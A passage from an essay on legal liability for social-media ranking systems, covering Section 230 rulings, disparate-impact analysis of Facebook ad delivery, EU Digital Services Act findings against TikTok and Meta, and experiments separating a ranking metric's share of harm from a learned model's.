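Rogers also held that Section 230 protects features at issue in the two big state cases. One is the matching of adults with children, the best evidence against Meta's ranking in New Mexico. Another is the endless feed, which Judge Kuhl let the Los Angeles jury consider. State judges don't have to follow federal trial judges' readings of a federal statute, so companies can face liability in one court for a feature that another has held is protected. Rogers did allow claims that the companies failed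 to warn users. In later rulings she expressed "skepticism" about such claims, according to the Ninth Circuit, but let them continue "for now".

The leading case for plaintiffs, Lemmon v. Snap (2021), also comes from the Ninth Circuit. Three young men in Wisconsin died when their speeding car left the road and hit a tree. One of them had just opened Snapchat's Speed Filter, which printed the user's speed on a photo, and many users believed that the app rewarded speeds above 100 miles an hour. The parents sued Snap for negligent design, and the court let the suit go forward because Snap could have removed the filter without altering anything its users posted. In TikTok v. Eighth Judicial District Court (2025), Nevada's Supreme Court likewise let the state's suit over the design of TikTok's app go forward.

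Lemmon has little bearing on ranking, because nobody in that case saw a harmful post. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, did contradict the companies' argument in Anderson v. TikTok (2024). Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. The court held that TikTok's choice and promotion of the video was its own speech, and that Section 230 covers only information that someone else provides. It added that it might have decided differently if she had found the video by searching for it.

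Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) called this "pure poppycock". One objection is that every publisher expresses something by selecting other people's work, so a law that protects publishers would cover little if selection forfeited the protection. Another is "a new moderator's dilemma", a phrase from the full title of *Anderson, Algorithms, and Section 230 After NetChoice*. If filtering out bad posts makes a feed the company's own speech, the company may be safer not filtering, which is the incentive Congress set out to remove in 1996. But the Anderson decision matches how people experience a feed, because a ten-year-old who opens TikTok sees what TikTok puts in front of her without having asked for any of it.

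### Is a feed the company's own speech?

The Third Circuit took its premise from an argument the companies had made themselves. Texas and Florida had passed laws limiting the platforms' freedom to remove or demote posts, and NetChoice, a trade group that includes the big platforms, challenged the laws under the First Amendment. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court agreed that a platform expresses itself, much as a newspaper's editors do, when it applies its own standards to decide what appears in a feed.

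So companies now say that the feed is their protected speech when a state tries to control it, and that it consists of other people's speech when someone sues over what it showed. Both positions can be true, just as the editor of a poetry anthology expresses her taste by choosing poems she didn't write. New York's Appellate Division, Fourth Department, an intermediate appeals court, accepted both positions in *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a suit over the murder of ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. The plaintiffs said that social media had addicted and radicalised the gunman, Payton Gendron. By three votes to two, the court held that recommending posts is publishing, which Section 230 protects, and also an editorial decision, which the First Amendment protects, according to Cahill's *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect* (2025).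 Casemine's *Patterson v. Meta* highlights the phrase "Heads I win, tails you lose" as a description of the result for the companies.

The anthology comparison is less useful to a company that also claims to be neutral. The editor's selection is expressive because she read the poems and preferred some to others. When a company defends its ranking by saying that users' clicks determined it entirely, it denies that anyone there had such a preference.

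The justices in Moody recognized this difficulty but did not resolve it. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion did not address feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online", without applying the company's own content standards. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, wrote separately that an algorithm which just shows users whatever it predicts they will like might have a weaker claim to protection. She also asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts those are.

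For a learned ranking, the answer to her question depends on how much of the decision people kept for themselves. The owners in her example chose to oppose hatred, though the model decided what counted as hatred. A company that ranks by predicted comments has chosen only to show people what they will comment on, and it is hard to say what message that sends. Real feeds mix the two kinds of decision. Facebook's model for demoting posts that users would call "bad for the world" applied a standard about content, while the engagement predictions in the same feed did not. A company could cite the demotion model to claim protection for the whole feed. A plaintiff would reply that the engagement predictions caused the harm, and Moody doesn't settle whether a court may separate the two. The court in Anderson treated TikTok's feed as expression without resolving this, so even those who like the result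 can doubt its premise.

### The Buffalo ruling

The Buffalo case brought several of these questions to New York's highest court, including whether social media platforms are products at all (New York Court of Appeals, *Case Issue Statements*, 2026). On 23 November 2026 the court dismissed the claims by four votes to three. For the main defendants, Meta, Google, YouTube and Reddit, it relied on causation rather than Section 230, holding that Gendron's attack was not "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of how they had designed their platforms (Peltz, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026). In legal terms, his decision to murder people broke the chain of causation.

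This defence is narrower than neutrality or immunity. Under it, a company may be responsible for its ranking, but this harm was too remote from that ranking. The majority added in a footnote that the platforms' "assertedly addictive features" had allegedly harmed the gunman rather than the plaintiffs directly. A teenager suing over her own addiction would not face the same obstacle.

Judge Caitlin Halligan cast the fourth vote for the companies. According to Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, she agreed with the three dissenters that the plaintiffs had properly alleged that the companies "tortiously designed addictive products". Four of the seven judges therefore sided with the plaintiffs on that point. But she disagreed with the dissenters about whether the companies could be liable for the shooting, which Gendron had researched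 and planned at length. She knew of no court that had held provocative content to be the legal cause of a violent crime, and she feared that liability would become very broad if it required only a correlation between social media use and some harmful act. The dissenters would have let the families try to prove the link. Judge Jenny Rivera cited Gendron's diary, in which he called himself an online "addict" whose "mental health has seriously degraded".

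Goldman reports that the court upheld the dismissal of claims against the smaller defendants, Discord, Amazon, Twitch and 4chan, under Section 230 because the plaintiffs had never said which of the companies' features were addictive. For the larger companies, the court neither adopted nor rejected the lower court's ruling that Section 230 covers ranking.

### Design claims and content claims

Critics of the 2026 verdicts think that a complaint about infinite scroll is really a complaint about the posts it delivers. After the Los Angeles trial, Meta argued that K.G.M. was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. The Ninth Circuit has warned for years against "artful skirting" of Section 230 by plaintiffs who relabel their claims.

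Some evidence suggests that lawyers have chosen their words with Section 230 in mind. Caitlin Burke of Stanford University analysed seventy individual complaints from the federal addiction litigation. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Burke on Section 230 and Design Defects* (2026), she set out to show how plaintiffs "translated" harms from algorithms, notifications and image filters into the language of product liability, which she regards as an important way around the statute. But lawyers always fit injuries into the categories the law provides, and careful wording doesn't make a claim false.

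The plaintiffs' better reply came from Shannon Stevenson, Colorado's solicitor general, who told the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 that the states were complaining about features that the companies could fix "without looking at any third party content at all", as quoted in The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026). A programmer can switch off infinite scroll, for example, without reading a single post. Infinite scroll needs content to do harm, but the feature can still be at fault, just as faulty wiring is to blame for a television fire even if people sat near the set only to watch a programme.

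Stevenson's test would also allow many claims against a ranking metric, because a company can cut the weight it gives comments without looking at any post. Claims about the learned policy are harder to fit, because someone has to read the threads to discover that a model has learned to promote pile-ons among teenagers. A duty to read them looks much more like a duty to monitor content. If courts applied the test literally, Section 230 would protect companies less against claims about their choice of metric than against claims about the behaviour that training produced.

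Courts that follow Force apply the test differently. They ask whether the claim is about how a company arranges other people's posts, and a claim about ranking weights always is. The Knight Institute (2026) proposed a compromise to New York's highest court. Under it, Section 230 would protect ranking unless the ranking materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, and would not protect separate design decisions. This rule would allow most of the Los Angeles claims and bar most complaints about engagement ranking, including the Rohingya's.

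### Where the courts divide

The Second, Fourth and Ninth Circuits hold that Section 230 protects recommendations of other people's posts, but the Third Circuit holds that it does not protect a feed like TikTok's. Parents in Philadelphia can therefore bring a claim that a federal court in Richmond or San Francisco would dismiss. The Supreme Court could settle the disagreement, but it declined to hear M.P., and Goldman noted in *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)* that TikTok abandoned its appeal in Anderson.

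The count overstates support for the majority view. All three judges in the Rohingya case thought their own court had read Section 230 too broadly, and ruled for Meta because precedent bound them. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would have limited "publisher" to activities such as deciding whether to publish, withdraw or alter content, and excluded those that "promote or recommend content or connect users to each other" (quoted in *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, Forster, Parker and colleagues, 2026). Nelson, who wrote the ruling for Meta, said in a separate opinion that the court had created an all-purpose shield for internet platforms. The refugees asked a larger panel of the court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed the request (*Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, Curley, 2026). In Texas, Judge James Ho also argued for a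 narrower reading in a July 2026 dissent, which *A Win for Social Media Platforms in Texas Is Marred* (Calvert, 2026) criticises as a threat to speech.

The Ninth Circuit has made the defence less valuable to companies that expect to win with it. In August 2026 a different panel, ruling in the federal addiction cases, held that Section 230 is a defence against liability and not a right to avoid trial. Meta therefore could not appeal until the trial court reached a final judgment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the full court had said in the Roommates.com case that the law must also protect websites from "costly and protracted legal battles". The ruling affects some 2,400 federal suits, by The Next Web's count. In those that reach trial, juries will hear what the companies knew about their products, and only afterwards will an appeals court decide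 whether Section 230 covers the design of those products.

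## The case that the company answers for the result, whatever produced it

A landlord who rents his flats only to friends of his current tenants may never think about race. If those tenants are all white, most of their friends probably are too, so Black families will seldom get a flat. Under American housing law, a Black family can sue without proving that he meant to keep them out. If they show that his rule had that effect, he has to justify the rule, and nobody needs to work out why the tenants' friends are mostly white.

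The same reasoning applies to a ranking system. The company chose the metric, deployed the behaviour that training produced and earned money from both, so a court could hold it responsible for the result without deciding which of the two was to blame. Discrimination law already works roughly like this, and researchers have shown how it might apply to advertising. The European Union's Digital Services Act instead requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their systems create.

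### Lumberjacks and cashiers

An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, and Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Critics had mostly attacked the first step. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica, an American news site, placed housing ads that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities", and Facebook later removed many such options. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) examined whether Facebook would deliver an ad unevenly in the second step, even when the advertiser had asked to reach everyone.

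The researchers advertised eleven kinds of job, including lumberjack, nurse and taxi driver, with links to real job listings. Each job had five versions of the ad, four with a photo of a person (a white or Black man or woman) and one with nobody in it. They ran all 55 ads for the same 24 hours, with the same bidding strategy and target audience, and asked Facebook to get clicks for each. The lumber ads reached an audience that was about 90 per cent men and just over 70 per cent white. Ads for supermarket cashiers reached audiences of up to 85 per cent women, and ads for taxi drivers up to 75 per cent Black users. The audiences for housing ads varied by race but hardly by sex. White users made up an estimated 27 per cent of the audience for luxury rentals and 49 per cent for cheap houses.

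Facebook reports the sex of the people an ad reached but not their race, so the researchers took names from North Carolina's public voter records and uploaded those of white voters from one group of cities and Black voters from another. They could then estimate viewers' race from the locations Facebook reported. They ran each housing ad again with the cities swapped, in case regional tastes explained the results. They didn't do this for the job ads, so regional tastes may explain some of the racial differences there. This problem doesn't affect the figures for sex, which Facebook reported directly.

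An uneven audience could have come from the advertiser, from the market or from Facebook's own predictions. The researchers were the advertiser, and they targeted the same people every time. The market can skew an audience because some users cost more to reach, and an ad with a small budget loses the auctions for them. When the researchers ran one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50, the share of men fell from over 55 per cent at the lowest budgets to under 45 per cent at the highest, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women. But the lumber and cashier ads had the same budget and targeted the same people at the same time, so they faced the same competition.

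The researchers tested whether Facebook's system might only have been responding to users' behaviour, for example by no longer showing the lumber ad to women after the first few ignored it. They took pictures likely to interest men or women and made them 98 per cent transparent, so that a person saw a blank white square although the file still held the picture. When they targeted all American adults, the squares made from "male" pictures went to an audience of roughly 60 per cent men, and those made from "female" pictures to one of roughly 45 per cent men. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had evidently read the files and predicted who would be interested.

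Even this doesn't settle whether the metric or the learned policy was at fault. If women really are less likely to click on ads for lumber jobs, Facebook's predictions were right, and the problem is that a system built to get clicks treats job ads like product ads. If women would have clicked as often as men but the model had learned a stereotype from other ads, the predictions were wrong, and a better model would have spread the ad more evenly under the same metric. Ali and colleagues couldn't tell which was true, because they saw clicks only from people Facebook had already picked, but women who never saw the lumber ad lost the same chance in both cases.

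They were careful to call the differences "skew". A cosmetics ad that goes mostly to women is unlikely to break any law, but American law forbids discrimination in ads for jobs, housing and credit, where the same skew might be illegal.

### The housing charge and the Dutch ruling

On 28 March 2019, a few days before the study appeared, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination. Much of the charge concerned the options that let advertisers exclude people. But HUD also alleged that Facebook's delivery system could keep an ad from some groups even when the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. Facebook answered that HUD had "no evidence" of this. Ali and colleagues then provided some evidence from housing ads they had placed.

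The Justice Department took over the case and settled it in June 2022, so no court ruled on the charge. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed, and agreed to build a system that evens out who sees housing ads, which became its Variance Reduction System.

Facebook had also tried to shift responsibility to its advertisers. In an earlier discrimination suit, it invoked Section 230 and argued that they were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues call this misleading, and their experiment supports them, since they hadn't chosen the men who saw the lumber ad or excluded the women who didn't. In 2023 a California appeals court rejected the Section 230 defence in a suit by Samantha Liapes, who said that Facebook had kept insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The court held that Facebook's own tools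 for deciding who saw an ad could contribute materially to illegal discrimination. This reading of the law is much more favourable to plaintiffs than the one applied to the Rohingya refugees. Plaintiffs have an advantage in advertising cases like this one because an insurance ad is harmless in itself and the wrong lies entirely in who doesn't see it.

In the Netherlands, the women's rights group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the campaign group Global Witness complained that Facebook showed ads for typically female jobs mainly to women, though the advertiser had not asked for this. On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the national equality body, ruled that Meta had discriminated by sex and should have monitored its algorithm for this effect and corrected it. The Institute did not need to establish whether Dutch men were less interested in the jobs or the model had only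 predicted that they were. The Institute's rulings are not binding, so Meta faced no penalty.

Facebook's ad delivery can differ by gender even when jobs need the same qualifications, which comparing ads for lumberjacks and cashiers could not show. Basileal Imana, Aleksandra Korolova and John Heidemann tested this in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) by pairing ads for jobs that need the same qualifications but employ different proportions of men and women. Delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart both require a driving licence, but Domino's drivers are mostly men and Instacart's mostly women. Facebook showed the Domino's ad to a larger share of men, so qualifications could not explain the gap. The researchers found no such gap on LinkedIn, which suggests an ad system can work without one, although LinkedIn's users differ from Facebook's.

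The same three researchers applied the method to colleges in 2024. They found that Meta showed ads for for-profit colleges to a larger share of Black users than it did ads for comparable public universities. For-profit colleges in the United States have a record of high debts and poor results, so people can be harmed by seeing these ads as well as by missing the ones for public universities. In February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, sued Meta over this pattern in Washington, DC, under the city's human rights and consumer protection laws.

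### How disparate impact works

Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a plaintiff can show discrimination from a rule's unequal effects, without proving intent. The US Supreme Court accepted the doctrine for employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma for jobs that white workers without one were already doing well, and the requirement excluded far more Black applicants than white ones. The court accepted the doctrine for housing in 2015, by five votes to four.

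In these cases, the plaintiff must first show that a particular practice has a markedly worse effect on a protected group. The defendant must then show that the practice serves a legitimate need, as a strength test might for firefighters. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by pointing to another practice that would meet the need and do less harm to the group.

Meta could object at the first stage that its algorithm is not one practice, because ad delivery depends on a formula, several models, an auction and the habits of millions of users. Congress dealt with a similar problem in hiring, where an employer may combine tests, interviews and hunches. Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, if the plaintiff shows that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Few rules in American law come closer to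 fitting a metric and the behaviour learned from it. But this rule covers only employment practices, and it is unsettled whether Meta is responsible for one when it delivers someone else's job ad.

Housing cases are harder for the plaintiff at this stage. In the 2015 decision the Supreme Court warned that the plaintiff must show that the defendant's own policy caused a statistical gap, not just that the gap exists. Few plaintiffs could offer better proof than an experiment like that of Ali and colleagues, which held the audience, the budget and the competition fixed. But the experiment suggests a limit to Meta's responsibility. A letting agent who spends $1 a day may reach fewer women than one who spends $50, and that part of the gap comes from prices that other advertisers set. Meta still bears some responsibility for those prices, because it runs the auction.

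At the second stage Meta would presumably argue that showing ads to people likely to click makes advertising cheaper and spares other people ads they are unlikely to want. Most courts would accept that as a legitimate aim. The argument is weaker as a defence of using clicks to choose who sees a job ad, because an employer wants suitable applicants and clicks are only a proxy for them.

That leaves the less discriminatory alternative, for which Ali and colleagues suggest several options. Facebook could switch off its predictions for job and housing ads and show them to a random sample of the audience. It could move these ads out of the feed into a listings page that anyone can search. It could also let advertisers set the mix of people they want to reach, within the law, or build a fairness requirement into delivery. None is sure to work. The researchers warn that switching off the predictions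 would leave the skew that comes from prices, and a random sample would include many people who don't want a job.

At this point the plaintiff comes close to naming a fault, because any alternative they propose changes some part of the system. But they can choose any change that works. If a fairness requirement would even out the audience for lumber job ads, they don't have to prove that leaving it out was the original mistake, or that the model had misjudged women.

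The US government has largely stopped bringing such cases since 2025. On 23 April of that year, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to make disparate impact a low priority. In September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints about jobs, moved to close those based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs and states can still sue over jobs and housing. But a private group can't investigate as HUD could, and has to begin with what outsiders can learn by buying ads.

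### The duty to look for risks

The Digital Services Act applies whether or not a victim sues. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces its strictest duties, which apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess, at least once a year, the "systemic risks" that their services create, such as risks to children, elections or public health. The risks may stem from the "design or functioning" of the service, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. A platform therefore has to assess a risk whether the metric, the learned policy or the users produced it.

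Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that a platform must specifically consider whether and how the design of its recommender system influences the risks. Article 35 then requires reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. If a platform fails in either duty, the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

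Like disparate impact law, the Act does not require anyone to find the point in the system where things went wrong. But it does not quite impose liability for results. A platform can break the law by failing to assess the risk, before anyone can prove an injury. It can also comply while some of its users come to harm, provided that it assessed the risk honestly and took effective measures. The fines do not go to the people who were hurt.

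The Commission opened its case against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and its case against Meta three months later, according to Schjødt's *Addictive platform design under DSA scrutiny*. It has since issued preliminary findings on the design of both companies' feeds, first in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) and then in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). A further set, in November, concerned TikTok's "For You" feed, the stream of recommended videos users see when they open the app. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reported what officials told journalists about these findings.

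| | TikTok, 6 February 2026 | Meta, 10 July 2026 | TikTok, 6 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design at issue | Infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender | The same features on Instagram and Facebook | The recommender's habit of following one video with many like it |
| Faults in assessing the risk | Disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often users open it | Disregarded minors' use at night, and how optimising reels and stories could lead to compulsive use | Failed to analyse properly some risks that TikTok's own assessments had identified |
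| Faults in reducing it | Screen-time tools are easy to dismiss, and parental controls take time and skill | Much the same, and advice pages do too little | Varying the feed doesn't work, and "not interested" stops working after a while |
| Changes wanted | Disable infinite scroll over time, add effective screen breaks and adapt the recommender | Turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective breaks and make the recommender "less engagement-oriented" | Recommend by what users say they want, rather than by signals such as viewing time |

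In February and July the Commission listed the recommender alongside infinite scroll and notifications, and it didn't divide the blame among them in its statements. A European regulator can consider the combined effect of all three on a girl who spends an evening on Instagram, but the jurors in Los Angeles had to judge the design without considering recommendations.

TikTok called the February findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction" of its platform and promised to fight them by every available means, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). It rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). Both companies have the right to examine the Commission's evidence and respond before it decides. Neither addictive-design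 case appeared to have ended in a final decision or binding commitments by early December 2026, so the Commission's findings remain its side of the argument.

### Twenty thousand videos

The Commission's November findings on TikTok are the closest that any regulator has come to judging a learned ranking by its results alone. Officials told reporters that, to their knowledge, nobody had taken such action before. They excluded illegal videos and videos that break TikTok's rules, and concentrated on material such as "what I eat in a day". One such video is harmless, but the Commission objects that a teenager who lingers over it may be shown hundreds more.

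Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design, and also had TikTok's internal documents and data. But one official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm", and for this purpose that is probably right. Testers can see that the feed keeps serving videos about thinness to someone who has pressed "not interested", whether or not the model correctly predicted that they would keep watching.

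Isola shows how little TikTok's 2025 risk assessment reveals about such sequences. TikTok acknowledged that repeatedly viewing similar videos could harm people even when each video obeyed its rules. It then gave one set of ratings to a broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges, and rated the risk remaining after its safeguards as "Medium". It based that rating partly on the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that these removals are irrelevant to the problem, because TikTok allows the videos in a rabbit hole. She would judge the safeguards by how often, and for how long, users still get a harmful run of similar videos.

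That is a test of results, and TikTok could already run it. But the remedy the Commission proposed is a change to the inputs. It wants the feed to rely on what users say they want, which amounts to changing the metric. So the distinction between metric and learned policy may matter little in deciding whether TikTok broke the law, but it does matter in specifying what TikTok should do.

The European Commission also found fault in July with TikTok's treatment of minors' accounts. It said TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos to other users through the For You feed, which is a much simpler request. An engineer can do this without knowing what the model has learned. It resembles the flat rule that would have kept Instagram from suggesting children's accounts to adults in New Mexico.

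Some lawyers doubt that the Act reaches this far. The law firm Slaughter and May points out that the Act neither defines nor expressly prohibits "addictive design", and questions whether the Commission can force a company to redesign its product on "such a vague legal basis". The firm also notes that demanding a less engagement-oriented recommender challenges the purpose of recommenders and what advertisers pay for. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) likewise calls the legal basis of the Meta findings contestable, and the findings themselves largely strategic and symbolic. An earlier Verfassungsblog post (2026), however, suggested that the February findings might be a "game-changer" for users' well-being.

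The Commission can fairly defend its reading of the Act. The preamble mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions" as a possible source of risk, and Article 34 covers serious harm to physical and mental well-being in general. A law written around risks doesn't have to list every design that might create one. The specific changes the Commission wants are harder to defend, because Article 35 leaves the platform some choice of measures, as long as they are effective, and the EU is preparing a separate Digital Fairness Act that would deal with features such as autoplay more directly.

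### What are the engineers supposed to fix?

Engineers have a practical objection to holding the company responsible whatever the cause. In the invented feed that showed teenagers pile-ons, the metric was sound, and the fix was to retrain the model on teenagers' answers. If a regulator fines the company and tells it only that its feed harms teenagers, the engineers may drop the sound metric and go back to counting comments, which would make the feed worse.

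One argument for holding the company responsible is that it can find out what went wrong and hardly anyone else can. Lawyers have long argued this way about ordinary products. In 1944 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of Gladys Escola, a waitress whose hand was badly cut when a Coca-Cola bottle broke in it. Justice Roger Traynor wrote separately that the maker should pay even if nobody could prove it had been careless. He reasoned that the maker could anticipate some dangers and guard against them, whereas an injured customer knows too little about the factory to say what went wrong there. American courts later adopted much of his view for defective products. The EU's new product liability rules, which cover software, and California's AB 316, which stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, apply similar reasoning to AI.

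A platform is in an even better position than a bottler, since it can run A/B tests on millions of people. TikTok was running one on a safeguard at issue here. Martin recounts that Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old, killed himself in February 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. TikTok could therefore measure the safeguard's effect by comparing these users with the rest.

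The company can also, in principle, separate a fault in the metric from a fault in the learned behaviour. Its engineers could keep the metric and retrain the model on different data, or keep the model and change the weights in the metric, and see which version shortens the runs of harmful videos. An outsider like Ali can buy ads and watch where they go, but can't do either. Legal pressure for results therefore gives the job of finding the fault to the people who can do it. It should also give them a reason to look, whereas a company that expects to lose only if a plaintiff finds the fault may prefer not to know.

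This reply works best when everyone agrees on what a bad result looks like, such as a bottle breaking in a waitress's hand. In ad delivery, an engineer can compare a job ad's actual audience with the one the advertiser asked for, and can tell within days whether a change narrowed the gap. There is no comparable standard for rabbit holes. TikTok doesn't state in its risk assessment how much repetition its system tolerates, as Isola notes, and the Commission gives no number in the summary of its findings. Officials told reporters that they keep their exact testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Secrecy is sensible for catching cheats, but it also prevents an honest engineer at TikTok from running the regulator's test on a new version before releasing it.

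So the objection has some force, though the missing information is more about when the company has done enough than about where the fault lies. Even people who want tougher enforcement ask for more information on this. Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*, welcomes the November findings, which echo research by Amnesty International, but argues for clear and binding design rules instead of quick fixes.

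Unclear targets also invite crude responses. A platform that answers for every skewed audience, and can't tell how much skew is too much, might stop carrying job ads altogether. Disparate impact law guards against this to some extent, because the defendant can justify a practice and the plaintiff has to offer a workable alternative. Article 35 has a looser safeguard in the words "reasonable" and "proportionate". How those words apply to a recommender is still undecided. The EU's courts will probably give the first real answer, if the Commission confirms its findings and TikTok or Meta appeals.

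## What experiments show about the metric's share of the harm

Imagine a platform that raises the weight on comments and, in the same month, replaces the model that predicts them. Before the changes its feed harmed 10 users in every 1,000 over a year, and afterwards it harms 26. To learn how much of the rise came from the metric, the company's engineers would have to run four versions of the feed side by side on random groups of users: the old version, the new one, one with only the metric changed and one with only the model changed. In this invented case they find:

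| Users harmed per 1,000 | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old metric | 10 | 12 |
| New metric | 16 | 26 |

Undoing the metric change would cut the harms from 26 to 12, so 14 of the 16 extra harms would not have happened without the new metric. Undoing the model change would cut them to 16, so 10 would not have happened without the new model. The new metric alone adds 6 harms and the new model alone adds 2. The other 8 occur only when the company makes both changes, so each has two but-for causes and is counted twice, which is why the two shares add up to 24. Perhaps the new model is better at spotting posts that start quarrels, which does little damage until the metric gives points for quarrels.

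One could divide the 16 harms by averaging each change's effect over the two possible orders. The new metric adds 6 harms if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, an average of 10. The new model adds 2 or 10, an average of 6. Economists call these averages Shapley values, and they add up to the full 16. The method gives each change half of the 8 shared harms, but that equal split is a convention rather than a fact about the feed. A court might prefer another split, for example if the engineers already knew what the new model could do when they raised the weight.

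Under the substantial-factor test, a jury could find that both changes contributed materially to the harm without dividing it between them. The company's lawyers would point out that the new model on its own harmed only 2 more users in 1,000, while the plaintiff's lawyers would say that removing it now would spare 10. Both figures are correct, and the test has no rule for choosing between them. The choice may not affect what the company owes if it both chose the metric and trained the model. It would matter if an outside supplier had trained the model, or if Section 230 protected the company against claims about one change and not the other.

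### The model keeps learning

The four feeds would not stay as the engineers set them up. Retraining on users' reactions to the new metric would change the old model, so the feed that combines the two would disappear unless the engineers froze the model, and a frozen model gets worse as new users and subjects arrive. People who post for a living would also adapt to the new metric, and users in all four groups would see their posts.

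Retraining can also make the change in the model a result of the change in metric. Suppose the company never bought a new model, and the old one changed only because the new metric had changed what users clicked on. Then keeping the old metric would have kept the old model too, and all 16 extra harms would be due to the metric. The split of 10 and 6 makes sense only if the company could have made either change without the other.

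Even a small intervention is hard to isolate. In the field experiment behind *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), researchers added videos reminding people to sleep and checked whether the top of the feed had stayed the same. They found no change, but advised caution about the check because they had records of only the first 20 videos recommended to each user each day. If someone opened the app several times, as many as 80 to 90 per cent of those videos could have been recommended after the first reminder.

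Facebook's staff could come closer to the ideal experiment when they tested its 2018 formula, because they could change one weight and keep everything else the same. Outsiders usually can't change the weights, but they can compare a ranked feed with posts in date order, or rearrange the posts after the platform has picked them.

### The same tweets, ranked for a different goal

One outside study came close to changing only the metric. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants read both sets mixed together and answered questions about each tweet,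 including whether they wanted to see others like it.

Twitter's ranking showed users angrier tweets than date order did, by 0.47 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.) The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about those opponents, by 0.17. Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly better overall but liked the political ones less. So at least in politics, the system was raising engagement by showing people tweets they said they didn't want.

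The researchers then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, taking the ten that the person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's. The change of metric may not explain the whole difference, because the comparison also removed a model's mistakes. Twitter's feed used a model's predictions of what people would do, whereas the third feed used their actual answers. A real platform that ranked by stated preference would have to predict those answers, and would get some of them wrong.

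The new goal also helped less than the fall in hostility suggests. Hostility fell mainly because people got rid of tweets attacking their own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before, and Milli and colleagues found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about their opponents. A variant that broke ties in favour of tweets without such attacks did much better. A plaintiff who argues that Twitter should have ranked by what users want would therefore need to specify how, since two versions of that metric produced quite different feeds.

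About half the tweets were in the pool because Twitter had predicted that people would engage with them, and earlier recommendations had probably influenced whom people followed. A platform with thousands of tweets to choose from might get a bigger or different improvement. The study is still good evidence that ranking for engagement showed people angrier tweets than their own choices would have. It measured only how they felt just after reading each tweet, so it doesn't show lasting harm.

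### Ranking against date order

Twitter had been running a much larger experiment since 2016. When it introduced machine-learned ranking that year, it left a random 1 per cent of its users on a feed in date order. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this group, which included nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4 per cent of users who had the ranked feed. They measured how much further a set of tweets travelled with ranking:

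Amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw the tweets ÷ share of date-order users who saw them) − 1

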